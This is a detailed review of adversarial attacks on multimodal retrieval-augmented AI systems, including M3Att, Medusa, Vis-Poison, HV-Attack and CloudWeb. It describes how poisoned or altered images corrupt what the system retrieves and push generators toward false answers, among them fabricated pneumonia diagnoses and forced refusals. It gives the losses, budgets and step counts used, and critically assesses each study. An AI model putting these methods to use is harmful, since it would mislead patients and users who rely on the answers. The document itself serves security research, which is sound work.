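Chest X-rays in a medical collection all look much alike, so their embeddings form tight clusters. This helps an attacker predict roughly where a new patient's scan will fall, but it also makes the attack harder, because many genuine scans will lie close to the new one and a poisoned scan has to outrank them all.

The medical attack by Yang and colleagues, which they call M3Att, therefore uses one altered image for each of 40 clusters instead of a single hub. The systems under attack search by image, comparing a new scan with stored scans and passing the best match and its report to the generator. The attacker doesn't know the queries but has a sample of images from the same collection, and proceeds as follows:

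1. Sort the sample into 40 clusters and average the 50 embeddings nearest to each cluster's centre.
2. For each cluster, pick out the few available scans most similar to that average, alter each one briefly, and keep the most promising.
3. Move the chosen scan closer to the average with 500 PGD steps, within a budget of 16/255.
4. Rewrite its report so that it misleads, and add the pair to the knowledge base.

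M3Att also changes the text, in its fourth step. GPT-5 swapped diagnoses in the reports and rewrote them to make findings sound more or less severe or to change how urgent the follow-up seems.

The poisoned entries made up less than 1% of the knowledge base. With CLIP as the retriever on IU-XRay, a chest X-ray collection, a poisoned entry ranked first for 32.6% of queries, and at least one was in the top five for 75.9%. The test scans came from the same collections as the attacker's sample, so the clusters were bound to match them fairly well. The clusters might match scans less well at a hospital with different equipment or patients.

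Yang and colleagues also ran the attack without access to the model's internals, by trying small random changes and estimating the gradient from the results. Retrieval was about as successful as with full access, unlike in the query-based attack on MS COCO. One likely reason is that the chosen scans start out close to their targets. Each image took about 4.4 minutes, so all 40 took about three hours.

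The effect on answers varied a lot. The table gives results with SigLIP as the retriever and one retrieved entry per question. Yang and colleagues adjusted the scores so that 0 is the result expected from guessing and 100 is perfect. On yes/no questions, for example, a score of 90 means 95% of the answers were right.

| Task | GPT-5 before | GPT-5 after | Claude Haiku 4.5 before | Claude Haiku 4.5 after |
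|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, IU-XRay | 91.8 | 91.0 | 55.1 | 48.2 |
| Yes/no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 77.8 | 71.7 | 46.7 | 35.1 |
| Multiple choice, IU-XRay | 97.2 | 93.0 | 57.5 | 56.2 |
| Multiple choice, MIMIC-CXR | 81.0 | 73.0 | 61.9 | 55.0 |
| Tissue images, CRC100k | 95.1 | 85.8 | 66.0 | 59.6 |
| Tissue images, MHIST | 67.0 | 55.4 | 70.7 | 53.0 |
| Tissue images, PCam | 31.7 | 29.0 | 51.2 | 47.4 |

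Scores fell most on MHIST, a tissue classification dataset, while GPT-5's answers to yes/no questions about IU-XRay hardly changed. With CLIP as the retriever, GPT-5 scored 48.9 on MHIST under attack, compared with an average of 69.2 for unpoisoned systems across several retrievers. Because the comparison is with an average over retrievers, smaller differences with CLIP mean little, and a few scores under attack are above the average. Yang and colleagues put the overall loss at 8.78%.

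The changes were small because most questions didn't retrieve a poisoned entry, since only the top result was used, and because the entries that were retrieved sometimes didn't affect the model's answer. On queries where the retriever did return a poisoned entry, GPT-5 fell to the level of guessing on CRC100k but still scored 87.4 on the yes/no questions about IU-XRay. A strong model can check a written report against the patient's scan, while the text stored with a tissue image may be little more than a diagnosis to copy.

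Yang and colleagues also kept the altered scans but restored the original reports, and the generators' scores clearly recovered. This is close to an attack that leaves the text unchanged, and it suggests that altered pixels alone do little harm in such a collection. The attacker chose each scan because it was typical of its cluster, so its original report probably describes something similar to the new patient's condition.

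### One entry against every question

Ha and colleagues designed the broadest attack, which is meant to corrupt the answer to every question. They start with an image of random noise, and in its caption they claim that it is relevant to any query and instruct the model to answer yes. This isn't a clean-label attack of either kind, because nobody who looked at the image and caption would think they belonged in the store. It does show how many queries a hub can match when the attacker doesn't need to keep the image looking normal.

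In one version the attacker can inspect only the retriever and adds five entries, each aimed at the centre of the queries. In the other, the attacker can inspect every model and adds just one. PGD then raises three things together: the image's similarity to the queries, the probability that the reranker judges it relevant, and the probability that the generator replies "sorry". These are the results without reranking, with LLaVA as the generator:

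| Attack | MMQA: genuine entries found | MMQA: correct answers | WebQA: genuine entries found | WebQA: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 59.2% | 60.3% | 26.0% |
| Five entries, retriever known | 1.6% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| One entry, all models known | 5.6% | 9.6% | 44.9% | 0.4% |

In the WebQA tests, the generator receives two entries. Five poisoned entries can fill both places and remove all the genuine evidence, yet some answers still counted as correct. The single poisoned entry fills only one place and often leaves a genuine entry in the other, but almost no answers are correct. Missing evidence can't explain that, so the image and its caption must be affecting the generator itself.

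Ha and colleagues' "0% accuracy" result comes from WebQA, with another model, Qwen-VL-Chat, as both reranker and generator. That system answered only 22.7% of the questions correctly before the attack. The attacker also optimised the image on the same questions used for the test, whereas the MS COCO hubs were tested on thousands of captions they weren't built from.

The single entry also works less well when the reranker and the model writing the answers are different. With LLaVA as the reranker and Qwen-VL-Chat writing the answers, it cut accuracy on MMQA only from 49.6% to 47.2%, or from 51.2% to 46.4% if the reranker also saw the captions. Ha and colleagues suggest that one image is harder to optimise against two different models. The five entries aimed only at the retriever still cut accuracy to 8.8% in the same system.

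These five entries transferred poorly to other retrievers, much like the MS COCO hubs. Images that Ha and colleagues altered for one question at a time transferred far better. Such an image already shows what the question is about, and even without pixel changes it was the only result retrieved for 36.0% of MMQA questions. Altering the pixels raised this to 88.8%, and raised the rate of the attacker's answers from 22.4% to 56.8%. The visible content can still get the image retrieved if another retriever doesn't respond to the pixel changes, while a hub made from noise depends entirely on those changes.

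## How can altered pixels change the answer when no text is altered?

An altered image can spoil the answer by pushing the right entry out of the results, so the generator lacks the evidence it needs. The image can also influence the generator directly, because a vision-language model processes the retrieved image along with the question. But an attacker who can alter only pixels can't write a false answer into a caption for the generator to repeat.

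### Pushing out the right entry

Suppose a town archive answers questions about its photographs. The retriever compares each question with the images only, and the generator receives the top image with its caption. Someone asks, "When did the railway bridge open?" An attacker has altered the pixels of a photo of a different bridge and left every caption unchanged. The scores in this example are invented.

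| Stored photo | Caption | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway bridge | "The railway bridge, opened in 1887" | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Footbridge | "The footbridge, opened in 1932" | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Town hall | "The town hall, rebuilt in 1951" | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With *k* = 1, the generator now receives only the footbridge entry. It may reply that the archive doesn't give the date, or it may wrongly answer "1932", taken from the footbridge's accurate caption. If the model learned the correct date in training, it may still answer 1887, and the attack then fails. With *k* = 2, the generator receives both captions and can pick the right date because each caption names its bridge.

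The harm from losing the right image depends on what the generator learned in training. Liang and colleagues tested six recent models on questions about images, with and without the right image. They classed a question as easy if two other models both answered it correctly from memory, and as hard if both failed.

| Questions | Correct with the right picture | Correct with no picture |
|---|---|---|
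| Easy | 93.4% | 78.1% |
| Hard | 73.7% | 20.6% |
| All | 83.6% | 49.3% |

If an altered image were retrieved instead of the right one every time, accuracy in this test would fall by about 34 percentage points, assuming an irrelevant picture does no more harm than no picture. The loss should be smaller when the wrong entry resembles the one it replaces. This was probably the case in the test by Yang and colleagues, where the altered scans kept their original reports.

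As with hubs, displacement matters much less when the generator receives several results. Shereen and colleagues tested one altered page against every question put to a store of document pages, with CLIP as the retriever. After the attack, the share of questions for which the right page ranked first fell from 21% to 2–4%, but the share with the right page in the top five fell only from 44% to 43%.

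### Acting on the generator

Displacement leaves the wording of the wrong answer to chance. To choose the wording, the attacker has to change how the generator responds to the image. A generator writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and the pixels affect the probability of each token. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore measure how far it is from giving a chosen reply *a* to a question *q* about an image *x*:

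$$\mathrm{CE}\big(G(q,x),a\big)=-\sum_j \log p(a_j\mid q,x,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. For a reply of two tokens with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10, the loss is 3.91 + 2.30 = 6.21. If pixel changes raise the probabilities to 0.90 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.16. Each token is then the most likely one at its position, so a model that always picks the most likely token writes the chosen reply word for word. The picture doesn't have to show anything that supports the reply.

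Ha and colleagues used this method to make a model output "sorry", but they also gave the image a misleading caption. Shereen and colleagues attacked a store that contains only pictures of document pages, so the entire effect had to come from the image.

### One loss for two goals

Shereen and colleagues start with a page that is irrelevant to every question. They divide a set of sample questions into targets, $Q^+$, and all the rest, $Q^-$, and then alter the page to make the following loss as small as possible:

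$$L=2L_R+L_G$$

$$L_R=\sum_{q\in Q^-}S(q,x)-\sum_{q\in Q^+}S(q,x)$$

$$L_G=\sum_{q\in Q^+}\mathrm{CE}\big(G(q,x),a_q^{\text{false}}\big)+\sum_{q\in Q^-}\mathrm{CE}\big(G(q,x),a_q^{\text{true}}\big)$$

*S* is the retriever's similarity score. Lowering $L_R$ moves the page closer to the target questions and further from the others. Lowering $L_G$ makes the false answer more likely for each target question and the true answer more likely for every other question. The generator should then still answer correctly if the retriever returns the page for another question. In the universal attack, every question is a target, so the terms for $Q^-$ disappear.

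The same pixels have to serve both goals, which sometimes conflict. This invented example shows what happens to three colour values when the attacker gives retrieval twice the weight:

| Colour value | Effect of a small increase on retrieval | Effect on the false answer | Weighted total | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.8 | Up |
| Second | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.1 | Up |
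| Third | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | Down |

The second value moves up even though this makes the false answer less likely, and the third moves down even though this slightly lowers the page's rank. The more often these conflicts occur, the less the attacker can achieve within a fixed budget.

### Does the pixel budget hold?

Shereen and colleagues set the budget at 8/255 and ran 250 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step method described earlier. PGD normally limits the total change. In Captum, a software library for analysing neural networks, it searches only within a fixed distance of the original image. The formula that Shereen and colleagues print is different:

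$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)\big)$$

This formula limits each step but not the total change. The limit ε is about 0.031, while the step size α starts at 0.003 and falls to 0.0003, so the limit would never take effect. A colour value that moved in the same direction at every step would change by about 0.41 of the full range, or 105 brightness levels instead of 8.

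The formula is probably a misprint. It also adds the gradient of a loss that the attacker wants to reduce, which would increase the loss. The paper's appendix on budgets gives better evidence. In the 2025 version, Shereen and colleagues plotted success for budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. Even the smallest budget is larger than the first step, so the printed formula would have given the same result for all of them. But they report almost complete success with CLIP only from 8/255 upwards, which suggests that their program did limit the total change. They also describe the altered pages as almost indistinguishable from the originals.

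### Attacks on chosen questions

The main tests used 100 questions and 1,000 page images about artificial intelligence, with one relevant page per question. Shereen and colleagues compared three retrievers. CLIP is the oldest and smallest, and it wasn't designed for documents. GME and ColPali are newer models trained to find document pages. The generators, SmolVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3-2B, were small, with fewer than four billion parameters each.

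In one version of the attack, a single page had to make the generator give a different false answer to each of two unrelated questions. In another, it had to make the generator give the same refusal, "I will not reply to you!", to five related questions. The ranges in the table cover the three generators, and the attacker had full access to every model.

| Target | Retriever | Altered page first | In the top five | Answer score |
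|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | CLIP | 100% | 100% | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| One question | GME | 60–80% | 100% | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| One question | ColPali | 40–60% | 80–100% | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| Five related questions, one refusal | CLIP | 80–88% | 80–92% | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Five related questions, one refusal | GME | 20–24% | 56–68% | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| Five related questions, one refusal | ColPali | 12–20% | 56–72% | −0.02 to 0.46 |
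| Two questions, two false answers | CLIP | 100% | 100% | 0.88 to 0.93 |
| Two questions, two false answers | GME | 40–50% | 60–70% | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Two questions, two false answers | ColPali | 50–60% | 70–80% | 0.57 to 0.66 |

The answer score is the average similarity between the generator's reply and the attacker's answer when the experimenters gave the altered page directly to the generator. For one question, pages made for entirely different models scored 0.46 even though they probably had almost no effect, presumably because the usual reply and the false one were about the same subject. ColPali's lowest score of 0.55 is therefore close to the score for no effect. For the refusal, pages with no effect score about zero.

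The choice of retriever affects the answer score even though the retriever doesn't write the answer. Shereen and colleagues attribute this to the attack using the same pixels to influence both models, so the changes needed for ColPali or GME to retrieve the image leave less room for changes that influence the generator.

The retrieval rates for one question come from only five runs, each with a different starting page, so 60% means three successes. In the 2025 version, the altered page ranked first for the target question with all three retrievers. The rates for ColPali and GME fell in the later version, which used more starting pages but half as many steps.

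The retriever never returned the altered page for questions outside the target group. This mattered most in the attack on five questions, where the generator often gave the refusal to unrelated questions when the experimenters handed it that page directly. Part of the loss was meant to prevent this. Users wouldn't have noticed the failure, because the retriever kept the page from reaching the generator for those questions.

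Shereen and colleagues repeated the test for one question on 1,538 pages of restaurant companies' environmental and social reports. The altered page ranked first every time with all three retrievers, but the answer scores with ColPali were only 0.40 to 0.46.

### One page against every question

For the universal attack, Shereen and colleagues altered the page using 80 of the questions about artificial intelligence, then tested the altered page on the other 20. They again aimed to make the generator refuse to reply.

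| Retriever | Right page first before the attack | Altered page first | Altered page in the top five | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21% | 90–98% | 99–100% | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| GME | 58% | 0% | 13–19% | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| ColPali | 67% | 0% | 5–6% | 0.44 to 0.97 |

The generators were easy to manipulate whenever they received the altered page, but GME and ColPali almost never returned it. The attack was most effective against CLIP, which found the right page for only about a fifth of the questions even before the attack, so an operator who wanted accurate answers from documents would have little reason to choose it. The results were similar on the restaurant reports, where the altered page ranked first for 71–73% of questions with CLIP and at most 5% with GME and ColPali.

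Shereen and colleagues report scores for replies based on the retriever's top-ranked page. With SmolVLM as the generator, the universal attack scored 0.93 with CLIP and 0.00 with GME, consistent with the retrieval rates. The reported score with ColPali is 0.98, which can't be right if ColPali never ranked the attack page first. That score may come from a test that supplied the page directly.

### Why the newer retrievers resisted

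The universal attack depends on the modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings that also makes hubs possible. Shereen and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 100 questions and pages in two dimensions. With CLIP, the questions formed a separate group, so a single altered page could lie close to all of them. With GME and ColPali, the questions were scattered among the pages, and no single position was close to every question. This evidence is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot distorts distances between high-dimensional embeddings.

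A second obstacle is ColPali's scoring rule, MaxSim. ColPali embeds each small patch of a page separately, and MaxSim adds up the best match for each token of the question:

$$\mathrm{MaxSim}(q,x)=\sum_i\max_j\; q_i\cdot x_j$$

This should favour pages with a few exact matches over a page that vaguely resembles everything. In an invented example with two words and three patches, replacing the maximum with an average reverses the ranking:

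| Page | Matches for the first word | Matches for the second word | Sum of the best matches | Sum of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right page | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Altered page | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When Shereen and colleagues made this replacement in ColPali, the altered page ranked first for 25% of the test questions, up from 0%. The scoring rule therefore accounts for part of ColPali's resistance. It can't explain GME's resistance, because GME, like CLIP, makes one embedding per page.

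Larger pixel changes and more sample questions seem to overcome some of ColPali's resistance. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, did not tightly limit pixel changes and used about 30,000 sample questions instead of 80. In a store of about 1.2 million pages, ColPali ranked their altered screenshot first for 10.3% of unseen questions. They then added a screenshot made for Wikipedia questions to the collection about artificial intelligence that Shereen and colleagues used. It reached the top five for 12% of the questions there, about twice the rate of the page Shereen and colleagues had made for that collection. The two teams used slightly different versions of ColPali, so the comparison is not exact.

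When Zhuang and colleagues targeted groups of ten similar questions that they knew in advance, every altered screenshot ranked first with ColPali. They tested only retrieval, so it isn't clear whether the screenshots could also have controlled an answer.

### What happens when the attacker doesn't know the models

Shereen and colleagues also gave the altered pages to systems built from other models. For attacks on one question, the averages separate the two effects clearly:

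| Models the attacker had | Altered page first | In the top five | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever and generator | 76% | 98% | 0.87 |
| Retriever only | 76% | 98% | 0.45 |
| Generator only | 0% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |

An attacker who knew the retriever could get the page retrieved, and one who knew the generator could control the answer, but neither effect carried over to a different model. An attacker who knows only the retriever can still push the correct page out of the search results.

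An attacker who isn't sure which models a system uses can alter one page to work against several at once. Shereen and colleagues did this with all three retrievers and all three generators. For one target question, the page ranked first in every run with CLIP, in 40% of runs with ColPali and in none with GME. The universal version ranked first for 7% of questions with CLIP and for none with the others. When the system's own models weren't among those the attacker used, the page never reached the top five.

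All the models in these tests were small and had public weights. Shereen and colleagues expect larger models to be just as vulnerable to an attacker with full access, because models from 256 million to 4 billion parameters behaved similarly. They didn't test the large proprietary models that many companies use.

Attacks made without access to the models worked better when the changes didn't have to be invisible. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were each asked to draw a picture that would answer one question falsely, and the successful pictures contained readable text. Gemini's pictures ranked first in 60–100% of runs, but their answer scores of 0.40 to 0.55 indicated almost no effect. GPT-5's pictures ranked first in only 20–40% of runs, but their average answer scores were as high as 0.88. For five related questions, such pictures almost never ranked first.

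### Changing what the picture shows

Vis-Poison, the attack by Liang and colleagues, also works without access to the models. It changes something visible in the image but adds no captions or floating text. One of their questions is what colour the downspouts are on the Bull & Stirrup, a pub in Chester. They are red, and the attacker edits a photo of the pub to make them black. A caption such as "a pub on a street corner in Chester" would be true of both versions.

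The attack relies on a difference between captioning and answering. A captioning model describes the main subject of an image, usually without being given the question, while the generator looks for the detail needed to answer it. Liang and colleagues show this with a photo of a rooster. When they asked a model for a caption, its attention covered the whole picture, but when they asked how many toes a rooster has, its attention shifted to the feet.

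Liang and colleagues automated the editing with three components:

1. A planner looks at the question, the photo and the chosen false answer, and decides what to change.
2. An image-editing model makes the change and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
3. A verifier checks whether the new picture clearly supports the false answer.

After one round, 4,416 of 6,046 edits passed the check. From these, Liang and colleagues selected 1,260 pictures, split evenly between easy and hard questions and among nine kinds of edit. They added each picture to stores of up to 30,000 everyday photos. One system searched machine-written captions and another searched the images directly. Both gave the generator only the top-ranked picture, with no text.

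With 30,000 entries, the system retrieved the edited picture and gave the attacker's answer for 40.16–65.40% of questions, depending on the models and the photo collection. Retrieval alone succeeded for 57–88% of questions. The end-to-end rates are close to the product of the retrieval and answer rates, so failures at the two stages seem largely unrelated.

These rates probably overstate the threat to a real archive. The everyday photos came from two general collections, and the test apparently didn't include the original photo of each subject, so the edited photo of the pub competed mainly with pictures of other things. A real archive might hold several genuine photos of the same pub. The edit barely changes the photo's embedding, so the edited photo would have no particular advantage over them.

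The verifier also removed weak edits before the test. When Liang and colleagues kept every edit in a sample of 180, GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for 60.0% of them, compared with 73.9% of the edits that had passed the verifier. A real attacker can run the same check, but will then have no usable picture for some questions.

### False pictures against known facts

Liang and colleagues looked separately at questions that each model had answered correctly without a picture, because a model that can't answer a question unaided has little basis for rejecting what a picture shows. When they supplied the edited picture, the six models switched to the attacker's answer in 62.4% of these cases on average. Each model's average fell between 59.6% (Llama 4 Maverick) and 65.1% (Kimi-K2.6).

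This doesn't quite show that the images overrode firm knowledge. The instructions told the models to answer from the retrieved image, so a model that reported black downspouts was following them. Some questions also had only two plausible answers, such as whether a coin has an even or odd number of stars, so a model could have answered them correctly by guessing. But many retrieval systems give similar instructions, so their users are at risk regardless of the model's prior knowledge.

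Some edits worked much better than others when the generator received the picture:

| What the edit changed | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|
| Colour | 86.9% |
| One object replaced by another | 83.0% |
| Signs, labels or printed numbers | 78.6% |
| Texture or material | 76.3% |
| A person's appearance or pose | 74.0% |
| Shape or size | 59.2% |
| Background or lighting | 58.7% |
| Number of objects | 58.0% |
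| Position of objects | 53.9% |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the weaker edits require more precise counting or spatial reasoning. If so, these edits may become more effective as vision models improve, because a model must count the extra star to give the false answer.

### Why visible edits work on unknown models

Invisible noise shifts the colour values in directions calculated from the weights of one particular model. Many of those shifts will be in the wrong direction for an unrelated model, so the noise has little more effect on it than random noise.

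A visible edit works without those directions, because any model that can recognise a black downspout can give the false answer. The photo already resembles the question because it shows the right pub. The six generators, from five companies, gave the attacker's answer for 68.1% to 73.1% of the edited pictures. By contrast, the pages that Shereen and colleagues altered for one generator had essentially no effect on another.

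A visible edit can cause a narrower range of false answers than invisible noise can. It can show black downspouts, but it can't show that a bridge opened in 1932 unless the date appears in the scene, such as on a plaque. Each edited picture also supports a false answer to only one question, and anyone who knows the pub can spot the mistake. Invisible noise can make the model output a sentence unrelated to the picture, provided the attacker has the generator.

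## What happens when the user's image is altered and the database is left alone?

Many systems accept a picture along with the question. Suppose a visitor to the town archive uploads a photo of the railway bridge and asks when it opened. An attacker who can't change the archive may still be able to alter the photo before it arrives. The retriever then returns a genuine entry with an accurate caption, but for the wrong structure.

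The mathematics is much the same as for a stored image, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on which of the two embeddings changes. But altering the query affects the ranking more, because it changes every score, while altering a stored photo changes only one. In this invented example, the visitor's photo has the embedding (4, 3, 0), and the attacker's changes move it to (0, 4, 3).

| Stored entry, unaltered | Embedding | Score with the original photo | Score with the altered photo |
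|---|---|---|---|
| "The railway bridge, opened in 1887" | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| "The footbridge, opened in 1932" | (0, 5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| "The town hall, rebuilt in 1951" | (0, 3, 4) | 0.36 | 0.96 |

Reversing the whole order of the search results can reveal the attack. In an example from *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, an altered photo of a lamp brings back shelves and toasters. The paper proposes a subtler attack that moves the chosen items up or down while keeping the other top results roughly in place.

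### Evasion, not poisoning

Altering the user's photo is an evasion attack. The law firm Baker Botts, summarising NIST's categories, gives the example of markings on a stop sign that make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign. The altered photo never enters the training data or the knowledge base, so the attack isn't poisoning, even in the looser sense that covers stored entries.

An altered query photo affects only the question it comes with, whereas a poisoned entry can affect anyone whose question retrieves it. The next visitor who uploads an ordinary photo of the bridge gets the right answer. Someone who audits the archive afterwards will find every entry intact. The only evidence is the uploaded photo, if the system keeps a copy.

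The attacker has to control the image the user submits. Sometimes the attacker is the user. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Medusa* that someone might alter a medical scan to fabricate evidence of a misdiagnosis, then claim compensation from the hospital or an insurer. Otherwise the attacker must get an altered picture to an innocent user, for example by publishing it where people will download it and ask about it. One popular picture could then spoil many answers, but only to queries that include it.

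Attacks of this kind on image search predate multimodal RAG. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018) describes a single noise pattern that works on many query photos. The pattern cut standard measures of search accuracy by at least half and also disrupted results from Google Images. *QAIR* (2021) reports that an attacker who could see only which pictures came back succeeded 98% of the time against Bing Visual Search, with an average of 33 trial searches per image. Those attacks gave the user the wrong pictures, but in RAG a generator then writes an answer from the wrong evidence.

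### HV-Attack: irrelevant passages for an altered photo

*HV-Attack* targets systems that add the embedding of the user's photo to that of the question and search for the closest entries. The attacker tries to make the two things the generator receives, the user's query and the retrieved knowledge, concern different subjects. The changes to the photo come in two stages, both of which minimise a loss of this form:

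$$L=\big|\,s_{\text{own}}-0.4\,s_{\text{wrong}}\,\big|+0.6$$

In stage one, the attacker finds the picture in the database that least resembles the user's photo, and a captioning model describes both. $s_{\text{own}}$ is the altered photo's similarity to the caption of the original photo, and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is its similarity to the other picture's caption. If these start at 0.80 and 0.20, the loss is 1.32. Pixel changes that move them to 0.18 and 0.45 reduce the loss to 0.6, its minimum.

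Stage two starts from the photo produced by stage one and adds the question. In this stage, $s_{\text{own}}$ measures similarity to the question and the original caption together, and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ measures similarity to a text passage about the unrelated picture. This is closer to the retriever's task of ranking passages for a question. Each stage takes 50 PGD steps within a budget of 8/255. The attacker needs full access to the retriever.

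The generator then gets a separate copy of the photo with different noise, called X-Transfer. This ready-made pattern disrupts many models when added to almost any picture, so the attacker doesn't need access to the generator. But a user normally uploads one file, which the system passes to both models. An attacker would need control over the system's internal steps to supply two versions, so these results don't show what a single altered upload would do.

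The tests used 1,000 questions from InfoSeek, with 2 million image-text pairs to search, and 5,046 from OK-VQA, a similar collection, with 169,306 text passages. Retrieval counted as successful if any of the top five entries contained the correct answer. These are the results with BLIP-2 as the generator:

| Dataset and retriever | Retrieval before | Retrieval after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
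|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, standard CLIP | 50.6% | 14.0% | 41.8% | 31.0% |
| OK-VQA, fine-tuned CLIP | 74.6% | 31.8% | 44.6% | 31.3% |
| InfoSeek, SigLIP | 44.5% | 4.4% | 21.6% | 5.5% |
| InfoSeek, larger CLIP | 43.3% | 2.3% | 20.4% | 3.3% |

The two stages matter mainly against the fine-tuned retriever. An older attack, which only moves a photo away from its own caption, did slightly better than HV-Attack against standard CLIP, lowering retrieval to 12.8%. Against the fine-tuned retriever, it lowered retrieval only to 56.9%, while stage one alone lowered it to 54.5% and stage two alone to 37.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from targeting passages instead of captions.

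HV-Attack doesn't choose the wrong answer. It only makes the right one less likely.

### Medusa: a chosen diagnosis without access to the system

Medusa has a more specific aim. The system under attack takes a chest X-ray, searches a store of written reports for those that match it, and drafts a new report. The attacker wants a healthy patient's scan to retrieve reports of pneumonia, and minimises this loss:

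$$L=-\log\frac{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}+e^{s_{\text{true}}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the scan's similarity to the *k*-th false report the attacker picked, and $s_{\text{true}}$ is its similarity to the correct report. The constant τ, set to 0.07, magnifies small differences in similarity. With one false report at 0.30 and the true one at 0.40, the fraction is 0.19 and the loss is 1.64. Raising the false report's similarity to 0.45 and lowering the true one's to 0.30 increases the fraction to 0.90 and cuts the loss to 0.11.

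The attacker can't inspect the hospital's retriever, so Shang and colleagues compute the changes on surrogate models that stand in for it, using three medical image-text models and a general version of CLIP. To help the noise transfer, they add a penalty for pixel changes whose effects differ between surrogates. They also hold back some surrogates and use them to refine the noise afterwards. Without the penalty and the general CLIP model, the attack's success rate against one retriever fell from 66% to 55%.

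The test used 100 scans that the system had correctly identified as normal. The retriever returned five reports, and another model, DeepSeek, judged whether the new draft reported the disease. DeepSeek agreed with medical experts on 96.6% of 500 reports. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with LLaVA-Med, a medical model, as the generator. Edema here means fluid in the lungs.

| Retriever | Pneumonia, 2/255 | Pneumonia, 8/255 | Pneumonia, 32/255 | Edema, 2/255 | Edema, 8/255 | Edema, 32/255 |
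|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP | 98% | 98% | 99% | 83% | 90% | 94% |
| BiomedCLIP | 48% | 66% | 93% | 39% | 68% | 82% |
| MONET | 14% | 63% | 87% | 11% | 52% | 73% |

The headline claim of over 90% on average holds only for pneumonia with LLaVA-Med at a perturbation budget of 32/255, which is large enough to leave visible grain. The rate across both diseases, all three retrievers and both generators averaged 70% at 8/255 and 85% at 32/255.

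PMC-CLIP has the same image-encoder design as three of the four surrogates Shang and colleagues list, although they present all three retrievers as unfamiliar to the attacker. That may be why the attack succeeded against PMC-CLIP at the smallest budget. MONET and BiomedCLIP don't share that design, so their results are probably a better guide to how the attack would perform against an unknown system.

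The database also made the attack easier. For each disease, it held 1,000 reports of that disease and 1,000 normal ones, so a scan that no longer matched the normal reports could only match reports of the disease. A hospital's archive covers many conditions, so an altered scan might match reports of another disease instead.

Some of the false drafts were also easy to doubt. One described pneumonia in both lungs and then called the lungs clear. DeepSeek had instructions to count any definite sign of the disease, so it scored contradictory reports like this one as successes.

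### Clouds that pass as weather

*From Clouds to Hallucinations* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CloudWeb, an attack on systems that answer questions about aerial and satellite images. The attack adds haze and cloud to the user's image so that the retriever returns texts about weather instead of the scene below. Because people expect clouds in satellite images, the changes don't have to be as faint as noise in a photo.

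For each colour value *x*, the attack mixes in some of a cloud colour *C*, first as haze over the whole image and then as cloud in patches:

$$H=(1-\beta)\,x+\beta\,C,\qquad x'=(1-A)\,H+A\,C$$

The haze strength β is at most 0.15, and *A* is the cloud's opacity at that point. If a dark field has a value of 80, the cloud colour is 230, β = 0.1 and *A* = 0.6, the haze raises the field's value to 95 and the cloud then raises it to 176. This change of 96 steps is twelve times what a budget of 8/255 allows, but a viewer may see only a cloud.

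An altered image is plausible if the viewer has an innocent explanation for the change, and a limit on how much each pixel can change doesn't measure that. Han and colleagues instead restrict the changes to cloud-like shapes, penalise abrupt edges and aim to cover about 18% of the image. They describe the result as "ambiguity, not imperceptibility". When they showed one altered image to 30 people, 21 judged the cloud artificial, as did 19 of 37 vision models.

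The attacker doesn't need gradients. CloudWeb tries eight settings for the cloud's strength, softness and texture, combines them over eight rounds and keeps the ones that work best. This takes about 43 seconds per image and requires a copy of a retriever's encoders. Han and colleagues ran it on 700 images with questions and counted how often a text about weather reached the top five:

| Retriever | No attack | Random cloud | Cloud optimised for this retriever | Cloud optimised for GeoRSCLIP |
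|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP | 0.7% | 5.6% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| RemoteCLIP | 0.9% | 1.1% | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| OpenAI CLIP, smaller | 0.9% | 4.3% | 12.9% | 23.3% |
| OpenAI CLIP, larger | 0.9% | 15.3% | 39.3% | 32.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.4% | 3.6% | 19.9% | 26.9% |

Han and colleagues conclude that the attack weakens somewhat when transferred to another retriever, but in their figures it weakened on only one of the four. On the other three, clouds made for GeoRSCLIP worked better than clouds made for the retriever being attacked. The most likely explanation is that the search was so short that it often missed good settings. If so, RemoteCLIP is more vulnerable than its low figures suggest. Clouds probably also transfer better than noise for the same reason that visible edits do.

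However, the attacker has little control over the topic of the retrieved texts. Blurring the image changed the top five for more than 99% of questions but hardly ever brought in weather texts, so disrupting a search is much easier than steering it. When Han and colleagues targeted groups of weather texts separately with GeoRSCLIP, texts about cloud reached the top five for 19.1% of questions, and texts about fog or haze for only 2.4%. A baseball field was still recognisable under the added cloud, so the retriever kept returning texts about baseball fields.

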